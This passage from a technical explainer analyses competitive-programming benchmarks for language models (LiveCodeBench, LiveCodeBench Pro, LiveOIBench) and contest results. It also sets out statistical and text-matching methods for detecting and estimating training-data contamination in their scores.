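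Some of the rankings further down are odd. GPT-5 Mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2025, scored 86.61%, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.60%. That gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so luck in the choice of problems probably doesn't explain it. The settings may explain it, because GPT-5.6 Sol used about 3,800 tokens per problem and GPT-5 Mini about 6,300, so the newer model may have done less reasoning.

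Other reversals in the table suggest that settings matter. An early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.87% with its "thinking" mode on and 56.94% with it off, although this mode is supposed to improve answers by letting the model reason at length first. When leading scores are this close, differences in settings can easily outweigh differences in ability.

Vals AI doesn't say how it weights the three levels. Its second-best score, 89.78%, can't be a simple share of 1,055 problems, because 947 solved problems would give 89.76% and 948 would give 89.86%. The company may have averaged the levels or several runs, or used a slightly different number of problems. Hard problems make up about a third of version 6, so they would count for about a third of the score whether problems or levels were weighted equally.

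Vals AI's comment that models are nearly perfect on easy problems and "struggle on the hard split" no longer fits the leading models. To score 90.52% overall, Claude Fable 5.1 must have solved about 71% of the hard problems if it solved every easy and medium one, and more if it missed any of those.

The 90.52% is the highest score in Vals AI's table, but LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists 93.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max. For the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, LLM Stats lists 83.3%, while Vals AI lists 80.69% with thinking and 69.86% without. A difference of two or three points between scores from different sources is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

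### LiveCodeBench Pro: restoring the hard problems

LiveCodeBench Pro appeared in June 2025 with 584 problems. It leaves out LeetCode problems because its builders considered them easier and more likely to be in training data. They collect problems during programming contests, before solutions appear online, and ask models to write programs in C++, the usual language of such contests.

A world-class contestant can typically solve one of its easy problems in about 15 minutes. Medium problems combine several known algorithms with less obvious mathematical reasoning. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve the hard ones. The first results were these:

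| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |

All the published easy and medium scores are whole multiples of 1/71, so they were probably computed on 71 problems per level rather than the full set of 584. On 71 problems, a score of 53.5% has a 95% interval of about 12 points either way. The differences between the models at the top of the table are still large enough to be informative, especially on medium problems.

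#### How the ratings work

The rating column treats each model as a Codeforces contestant. Let y_i be 1 if the model solved problem i and 0 if it didn't, and let π_i(r) be the chance that a contestant rated r would solve it, from the formula above. LiveCodeBench Pro chooses the r that maximizes

Σ_i [ y_i ln π_i(r) + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − π_i(r)) ] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²).

The sum is largest for the rating that best explains which problems the model solved. The last term pulls the estimate toward a typical rating μ, and σ determines how strongly. Without this term, a model that solved every problem would get an infinite rating.

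Pass rates depend on how hard the problems are, and ratings correct for this. In one comparison from the paper, o4-mini-high solves 75% of problems on "two pointers", a technique for scanning a list from two positions, but only 37% of problems on segment trees, a data structure for fast queries about ranges of a list. The segment tree problems are much harder, with an average rating of 2629, compared with 1777 for two pointers. Putting each average and pass rate into the formula gives the model a rating of about 1970 on two pointers and 2540 on segment trees. The paper's ratings, which use the difficulty of every problem, are 1923 and 2495, so the model is stronger on segment trees despite its lower pass rate.

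However, the correction is incomplete. If it removed every effect of difficulty, a model would get about the same rating in every Codeforces division. Across ten models, the average rating was 1456 in Division 3 but 1111 in the rounds that combine Divisions 1 and 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating fell from 1834 to 1580. LiveCodeBench Pro attributes the pattern to the kind of problem, since the lower divisions reward standard methods and the higher ones more often require an original idea.

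#### What the zeros on hard problems mean

The zeros in the hard column attracted attention, but they add little information beyond the ratings. A contestant rated 2116, the same as o4-mini-high, has only a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so a human at that level would also be expected to solve almost none. The zeros show that the models were well below the best humans in 2025, but not that they reasoned differently from humans of similar skill.

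The paper's error analysis is better evidence on that question. Its experts compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by humans with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an idea into code. It also failed the sample tests in the problem text 45 more times, but humans, unlike o3-mini, could run their programs on those tests before submitting.

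The models were also weaker on problems that depend on one clever observation. Most had ratings below 1500 on game theory and on greedy problems, where a program makes the best-looking choice at each step. They did better on problems that require known techniques or long derivations. Different problems can therefore be hard for models and for humans. A human contestant needs a lot of time to write a long but standard program, while a model may fail on a problem whose solution is short but based on an unfamiliar idea.

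Extra attempts also raised the rating of o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting, from 1793 with one program per problem to 2334 with ten, although it still solved no hard problems. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal for running code. LiveCodeBench Pro suggests that the terminal explains most of the remaining gap, because a model can use it to check a fast program against a slow, simple one on many small inputs.

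#### Later ratings

The 2025 results no longer describe the leading models. Codesota, another site that collects scores, lists LiveCodeBench Pro ratings of 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model rated 2887 should solve about a third of problems rated 3000.

Models with similar LiveCodeBench scores can now have very different ratings. In Vals AI's LiveCodeBench table, GPT-5 scores 85.91%, Gemini 3 Pro 86.41% and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.48%. The two Gemini models are about two points apart in that table but 448 rating points apart on LiveCodeBench Pro. Their ratings imply that Gemini 3 Pro has a 4% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview a 34% chance.

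### LiveOIBench: olympiad problems and human rankings

*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares models with contestants in informatics olympiads, which are programming contests mainly for school students. It contains 403 problems from 72 contests held between 2023 and 2025, with an average of 60 of the organizers' own tests per problem.

Olympiad problems award partial credit through subtasks. A subtask might limit the input to 1,000 numbers, so a slow method is fast enough, while the full problem allows a million. A slow but correct program gets no credit under the strict accuracy of APPS or the pass@1 of LiveCodeBench, whereas LiveOIBench gives it the points for the subtasks it solves. LiveOIBench then adds up a model's points in each contest and calculates the percentage of human contestants the model beat.

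They generated eight C++ programs per problem and kept the one with the highest score. The results are therefore closer to pass@8 than to pass@1:

| Model | Problems fully solved | Average human percentile | Contests with a gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 81.8 | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 60.1% | 72.9 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.5% | 71.8 | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.8% | 59.9 | 29% |

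At its standard effort, GPT-OSS-120B fully solved more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro but beat fewer humans. Partial credit explains some of this, since Gemini earned 51.3% of the available points and GPT-OSS-120B 49.2%. A few extra points can also move a model past many more contestants in some contests than in others.

A model's percentile among humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. On LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high's rating of 2116 placed it in the top 1.5% of Codeforces contestants. In LiveOIBench, GPT-5 had a higher estimated Codeforces rating, 2414, but ranked only at the 82nd percentile, because olympiad contestants are a much more select group. Codesota lists a lower rating for GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench Pro, 2176, and the best-of-eight scoring may account for part of the difference.

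Results from LiveOIBench and LiveCodeBench Pro seem to conflict on whether models are weak at dynamic programming, a method that builds an answer from the answers to smaller subproblems. With eight attempts, GPT-5 fully solved 72% of LiveOIBench's implementation problems but only 47% of its dynamic programming problems. Zou and colleagues interpret this as trouble with creative observation and layered reasoning. In LiveCodeBench Pro, however, dynamic programming was one of only three topics on which o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level, a high Codeforces rank.

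Problem difficulty could explain the disagreement. Zou and colleagues compare pass rates by topic without adjusting for difficulty, and dynamic programming problems tend to be hard. In LiveCodeBench Pro, these problems have an average rating of 2431, compared with 2057 for implementation problems. The low pass rate on dynamic programming in LiveOIBench is therefore weak evidence that models are especially bad at that topic.

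### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

LiveOIBench found in October 2025 that all the models it tested fell short of the best human contestants. But one of OpenAI's strongest systems had already scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants at the 2025 IOI, and OpenAI's system had solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

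In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat the human finalists in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an event that OpenAI sponsored. It solved all five problems for the full 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) also reports that the system solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists did.

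The system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with software that let it use extra computing power during the contest, without internet access. It took about three hours on one of the two 2,500-point problems and longer on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks 52nd in Vals AI's LiveCodeBench table, so rank there is a very weak predictor of how a related model will do on much harder problems with more time.

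An Nvidia system then outscored the best human at the 2026 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with the top contestant's 498.27 and the gold-medal cutoff of 361.12. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

Much of a competition result can come from the system around the model. On the 2025 IOI problems, a smaller Nvidia model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, scored 291 points after specialized training. It scored 468, enough for gold, when run with a procedure that repeatedly generates, tests and improves programs. A pass@1 score doesn't measure the gain from such a procedure.

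GPT-5.5 did less well when it had only one attempt. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested it on three IOI tasks at medium reasoning effort and found that it had an advantage over the human contestants on only one. The contestants had five hours for the three tasks and could submit up to fifty programs for each.

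## Comparing scores on problems from before and after the training cutoff

The contest dates in LiveCodeBench let evaluators leave out problems that a model may have seen in training. Evaluators can also look for contamination by comparing the model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Leaving out older problems requires little more than correct dates. Finding contamination is harder, because a score can also drop after the cutoff if the newer problems are more difficult.

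### Scoring only the later problems

Jain and colleagues label each problem with its contest date and score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff, or after the model's release date if no cutoff is published. Comparing several models requires a time window that starts after the latest of their cutoffs.

For example, the DeepSeek models in the 2024 study came out in September 2023, while GPT-4o's training data runs to about the end of October 2023, so a fair comparison of the two has to use problems from November onward. The study's main results use problems from September onward for every model. This leaves out problems the DeepSeek models may have seen but includes about two months of problems from before GPT-4o's cutoff. If the contests were spread evenly over the period, those two months supplied roughly a fifth of the 349 problems.

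Using the release date as the dividing line is cautious, since developers stop collecting most training data before they release a model, but it excludes some problems that the model has never seen. A published cutoff excludes fewer, but it is usually accurate only to the month, and the developer may have fine-tuned the model on newer text. The method also assumes that the model can't search the web during the test. If it could, it could look up solutions published at any time.

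### The drops in the 2024 results

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, had the largest drop. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. The version trained to follow instructions also did much worse after August, both in code generation and in the other LiveCodeBench tasks. Because the base model's scores dropped too, Jain and colleagues concluded that contest problems were probably in its original training data, which would have affected every model built on it. DeepSeek's own researchers had noticed unusually high scores on the July and August contests and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

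Monthly scores are noisy because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month. A score of 60% on 18 problems has a 95% interval of about ±23 points. The real fall was probably smaller than the drop to zero in September, since the base model solved about 16% of the problems from all three sites from September onward. But even a fall from 60% to 16% is too large to be chance.

GPT-4o's scores dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023, just after its cutoff. Codestral, Mistral's coding model, had a pass@1 of 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones, but the evidence for this drop is weaker. If these scores cover all three sites and the problems were spread evenly over the months, the gap is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If they cover only LeetCode, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors.

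Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady for all the models, except perhaps in May and June 2023. The contrast with LeetCode supports contamination as the explanation, because a model that was merely out of date should have scored lower on newer problems from both sites. LeetCode solutions may be more common in training data.

Several other models had no marked drop on any site, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models. GPT-4 Turbo is the most informative because its cutoff was April 2023, before the first LiveCodeBench problem was published, so it can't have memorized any of the problems. If LeetCode's problems had suddenly become much harder in September 2023, GPT-4 Turbo's scores should have fallen too. They didn't, which is the best evidence in the study that memorization caused most of DeepSeek's drop. The steady scores of the Claude 3 models, whose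 cutoff was August 2023, are less informative because monthly scores vary enough to hide an inflation of a few points.

These results are evidence that a few models had inflated scores on older problems, mostly from one website. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) draws a much broader conclusion, claiming LiveCodeBench proved that reasoning "degrades significantly on novel problems". But a model's ability to reason doesn't change at its training cutoff.

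### When the later problems are harder

A study of a related task shows how easily difficulty can produce a drop. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, gave models a LeetCode solution and an execution path, which is the sequence of statements that a program runs through. The models had to find an input that would make the program follow exactly that path. The 509 paths came from 210 programs, and the researchers checked for contamination by splitting them at October 2023, the cutoff of OpenAI's o3-mini:

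| Model | Paths solved, before October 2023 | Paths solved, after |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.8% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 67.6% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 66.4% | 66.7% |

o3-mini's drop of about 6 points may not be due to contamination, since the other four models fell by an average of 7 points. Their cutoffs are later than every problem in the set, so any advantage from memorization should have helped them on both sides of the split, but three of the four still dropped. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to the length of the paths, which averaged 220 statements before the split and 289 after it. Models generally did worse on longer paths.

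The later group also appears to contain only 64 paths, since nearly all the scores in that column are multiples of 1/64. If so, a 6-point drop could be due to chance. The study therefore can't rule out slight contamination, but it shows that the drop in o3-mini's score is not evidence of it.

Comparing programming languages is another way to separate difficulty from memorization. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 721 LeetCode tasks from 2021 to 2025 in four languages. Its pass@1 in Java fell from 52.0% on tasks from before the cutoff to 32.8% on later ones. It fell similarly in Scala, from 35.8% to 21.6%, but stayed fairly steady in Haskell and OCaml.

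The tasks were the same in all four languages, so if the later ones were simply harder, scores should have fallen in every language. Memorization could explain why the languages differed. LeetCode provides no templates for Haskell or OCaml, so people probably post few solutions in them. Lang and colleagues also point to the small amount of Haskell and OCaml in training data.

The researchers don't report how the mix of easy and hard tasks changed over time, though, and they give no error bars. Their before-and-after figures also don't cover all the tasks. GPT-4o solved 38.8% of the Scala tasks overall, more than either of the Scala figures, so the figures must come from two of the six periods into which they divided the tasks. About 21% of GPT-4o's Haskell and OCaml programs didn't compile, compared with 6% of its Java programs. These failures may depend little on task difficulty, in which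 case they would partly hide a rise in difficulty. The results are evidence of some contamination, but they don't show how much of the drop it caused.

### Why the scores alone cannot settle the question

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that no number of before-and-after scores can show how much contamination raised a score. Their paper is mainly about forecasting, where researchers ask a model to predict events that have already happened. The model's score then mixes three things:

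- skill, which the test is supposed to measure
- recency, which is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close an event is to the cutoff
- leakage, which is memorized information about the outcome

Models can score lower on newer questions even without contamination, so a drop in scores after the training cutoff can be a false alarm. The researchers tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on a scale that compares the model's squared error with that of a crowd of human forecasters. On this scale, a model gains 0.07 if it gives 70% to an event that happens when the crowd gave it 60%.

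The gaps depended on how long a period the questions covered. When the comparison was limited to the same short period in 2026 for all five models, GPT-5.5's gap shrank from 0.061 to 0.008, and no model had a significant gap.

The proof itself is short. For code, let g be the number of days from the training cutoff to a problem's release, so that g is negative for older problems. The average score on problems released at g is

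score(g) = h(g) + L(g), with L(g) = 0 when g ≥ 0.

The honest score, h(g), is what the model would get without memorized answers, and L(g) is the part of its score that comes from memorization. L is zero for problems from after the cutoff, but for older problems the data show only the sum of h and L, which isn't enough to separate them. The average of L over the older problems, which Zhang and Stadie call the inflation, could therefore be anything from zero to the model's entire score on those problems.

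Suppose a model solves 50% of the problems from before its training cutoff and 40% of those from after it. The two sets may be equally hard, with contamination adding 10 points to the score on the older problems. Or the newer problems may be harder, with no inflation from contamination. Or the newer problems may be easier, and the model would have solved only 30% of the older ones without contamination, which added 20 points. Testing the model on more problems would measure both scores more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

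Steady scores don't prove that a model is free of contamination, because easier problems after the cutoff can offset the loss of memorization. The way the questions are written also matters. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written from papers known to be in the training data.

Most of this theory carries over from forecasting to code. The proof works for any score with a fixed minimum and maximum, including pass@1. Recency probably matters less for contest problems, because a correct algorithm doesn't go out of date, but h(g) also includes any change in difficulty, which matters more. The two exceptions are a test that uses several wordings of the same forecasting question, which requires a model that answers in probabilities, and a formula for how inflation grows as a model learns more of the leaked information.

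Code has a simpler formula of its own. Suppose a model reproduces a memorized solution with probability w and otherwise solves the problem with its honest probability p₀. Its chance of success is

p = (1 − w)p₀ + w,

so memorization adds w(1 − p₀). If w is 20%, a model that would honestly solve 30% of the problems gains 14 points, while one that would solve 90% gains only 2. Strong models therefore have less to gain from contamination on a benchmark near its ceiling, and the inflation is also harder to detect.

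### How a jump or a control model can help

To separate h from L, researchers need information from outside the model's own scores. Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to get it.

One way to detect memorization is to look for a sudden drop in scores at the cutoff. Problem difficulty and the model's legitimate knowledge should change gradually, but a model can't memorize a solution that appeared after its training data ended. If scores just before the cutoff are clearly higher than scores just after it, memorization is the likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, measures inflation only near the cutoff. It may miss some inflation even there, because solutions published in the last few weeks before the cutoff had little time to spread online and enter the training data.

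The other way is to compare the model with a control model on the same problems. Suppose a model falls from 50% to 38% across its cutoff, while a control that has seen none of the problems falls from 45% to 40%. The control's 5-point fall estimates how much harder the newer problems are, which leaves 7 points of inflation in the model's score on the older problems. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without contamination the two models' scores would have changed by the same amount, even if one model is better than the other.

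This assumption can fail if the control model is too weak. Suppose contests become harder and a strong model falls from 60% to 50%, while a weak control that solves only the simplest problems stays at 10%. Subtracting the control's change from the strong model's gives 10 points of inflation, even if neither model memorized anything. Zhang and Stadie saw a similar effect in forecasting. For one Qwen model, the estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055 when the control was the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-5, although neither figure was significant.

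The two methods can also be combined. If the aim is only to measure the jump, the control can be a model trained on the problems, as long as its own cutoff is at a different date. Its training would then not cause a jump in its scores at the date in question, so a jump there would indicate a change in the problems.

### Testing the methods on planted answers

Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by contaminating a model themselves. They trained two copies of an open-weight Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news-style articles about forecasting questions. The articles for one copy gave the outcomes, while those for the other had the same topics and lengths but with the outcomes removed. Both copies therefore gained the same background knowledge, but only one could memorize answers.

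The articles covered 988 questions from before an artificial cutoff in April 2026, and the researchers varied how many copies of each article went into the training data. With no copies, the two models did about equally well. The contaminated model's score improved by about 0.01 with one copy of an article, by about 0.04 with 16 copies, and by 0.063 with 64. The effect was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

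The contaminated model scored 0.052 higher on problems from the 90 days before the artificial cutoff than on problems from the 90 days after it. The other model's difference was only 0.012, and a false cutoff set 120 days earlier produced no significant jump. So the method detected the contamination at the right date, and background knowledge alone didn't produce a positive result.

However, the contamination had improved the score on the older questions by an average of only 0.024, less than half the jump. One likely reason for the difference is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had also learned to lean toward "no". This did little harm on the older questions but lowered the score on the newer ones, where "yes" was more common. A jump is therefore good evidence of contamination, but its size also includes side effects on uncontaminated problems.

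### Estimates for LiveCodeBench

Zhang and Stadie then applied the combined method to LiveCodeBench. Using published results for each of its 1,055 problems, they compared a model's scores on problems released in the 160 days before and after its cutoff. Their controls were models whose 2025 cutoffs came after the newest problem, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

The estimated jump was statistically significant for both the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (9.0 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (9.5 points). The researchers also ran the analysis at other models' cutoff dates and found no significant jumps. The drop that Jain and colleagues saw in 2024 for GPT-4o therefore remains after correcting for changes in the problems.

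They also generated one program per problem with each of four newer models and tested the programs themselves. The table gives all six estimates in percentage points. The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the ones adjusted for the mix of easy, medium and hard problems.

| Model | Training cutoff | Estimated jump | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | +8.9 | +1.5 to +16.6 |
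| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | +7.9 | −0.2 to +15.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | +0.5 | −5.8 to +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | July 2024 | +5.1 | −1.3 to +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to +7.5 |

The GPT-4o result is the most reliable. It hardly changed when the researchers used only one of the controls (9.4 points with Gemini, 8.6 with DeepSeek). It stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points when they compared periods of 100 to 300 days, although it was significant only for periods of 160 days or more. An earlier version of GPT-4o had a similar jump of 9.6 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adjusting for difficulty brings the lower end of the interval just below zero, and the researchers treat that result only as supporting evidence.

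They also checked whether the controls' scores jumped at the same dates, which would suggest a sudden change in the problems. They found no significant jump, but this check is weak. At GPT-4o's cutoff, the interval for the controls ran from −9.3 to +7.7 points, which allows for a change almost as large as the effect they were trying to explain.

For GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2, the intervals exclude a jump as large as GPT-4o's estimated 9 points, but not a jump of 5 points. A strong model could have memorized many of the problems and still show only a small jump. By the formula above, a model that would solve 86% of the problems without memorization gains less than 3 points from memorizing a fifth of them.

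DeepSeek-V3 had significant jumps in April and May 2024, but not at its July cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest that solutions from that spring may have entered its training data unevenly, and they don't count the result as a detection.

Leakage would make the estimate positive, so it can't explain GPT-5's large negative number. By the researchers' formula, a negative estimate means that GPT-5 did better on problems from after its cutoff than on those from before, relative to the controls, although their text describes the difference the other way round. Either way, the method assumes that without leakage GPT-5's scores would change in parallel with those of the controls, and this assumption evidently fails. The other estimates for newer models rest on the same kind of comparison, which is a reason for caution about them too.

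#### Why nobody can simply subtract nine points

The jump at the cutoff measures inflation only for problems from around that date. Inflation on older problems could be smaller, or it could be larger because their solutions have had more time to spread. To correct GPT-4o's overall score, the researchers would need to know how it would have scored on every older problem without contamination, and they tried two ways of estimating this.

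First, they compared GPT-4o with an early version of GPT-4, whose training ended before any of the problems appeared. The estimates ranged from 14.5 to 16.8 points. But the two models' quarterly scores were only weakly correlated (under 0.4), so the older model is probably too weak a control and the estimates are probably too high.

Zhang and Stadie also tried to extend the trend in GPT-4o's post-cutoff scores back to the earlier problems. The implied inflation for the August 2024 version ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the curve and period they used. They therefore report only the jump and give no corrected score for the benchmark as a whole.

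### Models with cutoffs after the last problem

The newest public LiveCodeBench problems are from April 2025. The cutoffs that Zhang and Stadie list show how quickly models have passed that date:

| Model | Training cutoff | Months of later LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Up to 7 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | December 2024 | Up to 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | Up to 3 |
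| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | Up to 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | None |

Only one month of problems postdates DeepSeek-V3.1's cutoff. At about 44 problems a month, a score near 50% would have a 95% interval of roughly 15 points either way. Every public problem predates the cutoffs of the last four models in the table, and almost certainly that of Claude Fable 5.1, the newer model that led Vals AI's final table with 90.52%. Contamination may not have affected that score, but LiveCodeBench's dates can no longer help to establish this.

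The more refined methods have the same limitation, because detecting a jump in scores at the cutoff and comparing with a control model both require problems from before and after the cutoff. Models with late cutoffs can still serve as controls for older ones, and the researchers used them this way.

Different training cutoffs also affect comparisons between generations of models. Of the 1,055 problems, somewhat more than a quarter are new to GPT-5 and none are new to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 scores higher on the full set, part of the improvement could come from its greater exposure to the problems. That part is probably small, since GPT-5 already scores about 86%, but the remaining gaps between leading models are small too.

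Contamination matters less when the score isn't the main result, as in Klassert's experiments on what happens inside models while they write code.

The time-window method still works for measuring ability with newer problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) used it to test techniques meant to make generated code more readable, faster or more secure. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, almost all of them lowered the share of problems the two strongest models solved, by up to 9.9 points. On LiveCodeBench Pro contests held after the cutoffs of all the tested models, none of them changed the share of problems solved by more than the margin of error.

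Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which is probably contaminated and close to its ceiling. A model that has memorized a working solution has little to gain from rewriting it and may break it. But the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro are also much harder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to their dates.

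## Searching training data and rewriting problems to find contamination

Researchers can check for contamination by searching a model's training data for the test problems, if the developer has published the data. They can also reword the problems and see whether the model still solves them. These methods are useful for APPS, BigCodeBench and the newest models on LiveCodeBench, where comparing scores by date doesn't work.

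### Matching text and matching program structure

The simplest method is to search for identical strings. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), OpenAI treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each test item into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and calculates the share of pieces that occur in the training data. It labels an item "clean" if the share is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80% and "suspicious" in between.

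Text matching works poorly for programs, because two people who write the same function will choose different names and spacing. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) therefore compares programs by both text and structure. The text score is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one program into the other, scaled so that identical programs score 100. The structure score comes from Dolos, a tool that teachers use to detect plagiarism. Dolos converts each program into a tree of its grammatical parts, which ignores variable names and spacing, and compares short sequences from the two trees.

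The text and structure measures each catch copies that the other misses. One MBPP task is to determine whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the reference solution compares the length of the list with that of the set of its values. The function `is_simple` in the training data does the same to a variable named `graph`. The pair scores 79 on text and 93 on structure. For another task, the training data contains a near-copy of the solution in which every line starts with `#`, so Python treats the whole program as a comment. This pair scores 91 on text and zero on structure.

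The researchers estimated that comparing the structure of every Python file in one corpus with MBPP would take 520,000 hours of processor time, so they ran Dolos only on the 500 closest text matches. They found these matches by sliding a window the length of each reference solution through the data, one character at a time. They counted a problem as seen if a match scored 100 on either text or structural similarity.

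### Seen and unseen problems

Riddell and colleagues searched parts of two public training datasets. The Pile contains text and code, and the Stack consists of openly licensed code from GitHub.

| Benchmark | Problems | Seen in the Pile | Seen in the Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 500 | 18 (3.6%) | 104 (20.8%) |
| HumanEval | 164 | 20 (12.2%) | 31 (18.9%) |

The creators of the Stack had already removed text matches for both benchmarks, so their filter missed many copies.

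StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems that appeared in its training data and 33.8% of the others. On HumanEval, the figures were 64.5% and 22.6%.

The problems StarCoderBase had seen might have been easier, so the researchers checked them with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile. Only two of the 104 MBPP problems from the Stack were also in the Pile. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of these problems, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall, so they were harder than average for a model that had seen almost none of them. This is good evidence that exposure helped StarCoderBase, although CodeGen-NL is a much weaker model and may find different problems hard. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 HumanEval problems in the Pile were also in the Stack.

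A matching solution in the training data doesn't always mean that the problem was there too. One MBPP task asks for the "closest smaller number than n", and its reference solution just returns n − 1. Similar programs appeared at least ten times in StarCoderBase's training data, but the model still got the task wrong, probably because nothing in such a short program connects it to that description. Dolos also gave a perfect similarity score to two functions that do different things, one counting the numbers in a list that are at least zero and the other those that are at most zero. But the search used only one correct solution per problem, so it will have missed copies of others.

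### Why searches give such different answers

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched StarCoder's training data, which also comes from the Stack, for 83 software engineering benchmarks. They found only 1.8% of HumanEval and 0.4% of MBPP. The HumanEval figure is about a tenth of what Riddell and colleagues found, and the MBPP figure is about a fiftieth, although Riddell and colleagues searched for only MBPP's 500 test problems rather than all 974.

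Much of the difference probably comes from what each search compares. Zhou and colleagues used a fast algorithm that compares a benchmark item with a whole file. It estimates their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of word pairs they share divided by the number that occur in either one, and flags the two as a possible match if the estimate is above 0.7. Suppose a benchmark solution has 30 different word pairs and someone has pasted it into a file that has 300 in total. Their similarity is 30/300, or 0.1, so the search misses an exact copy that a sliding window would find. The whole-file search had the advantage of producing few enough candidates, about 6,700 pairs, for people to check them all, and they confirmed 1,950 as duplicates.

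Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

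The judging step matters because embeddings alone produce many false alarms. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators labelled 540 pairs that an embedding search had picked out as similar, each made up of a training exercise and a task from HumanEval, MBPP or LiveCodeBench version 6. About a quarter of the pairs were identical or nearly identical tasks, another quarter shared some logic, and 51% were unrelated.

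Semantic duplicates don't necessarily make a score misleading. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on either exact or reworded copies of half the MBPP problems. With exact copies, its score rose from 46.4% to 63.0% on those problems but only to 48.8% on the other half. With reworded copies, it rose to 55.1% on the copied half and 53.6% on the other, and its HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. A gain that carries over to a different benchmark looks more like practice than memorization, so the 76% figure for Codeforces can't be treated as the share of problems whose results are invalid.

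### What the searches found for APPS, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench

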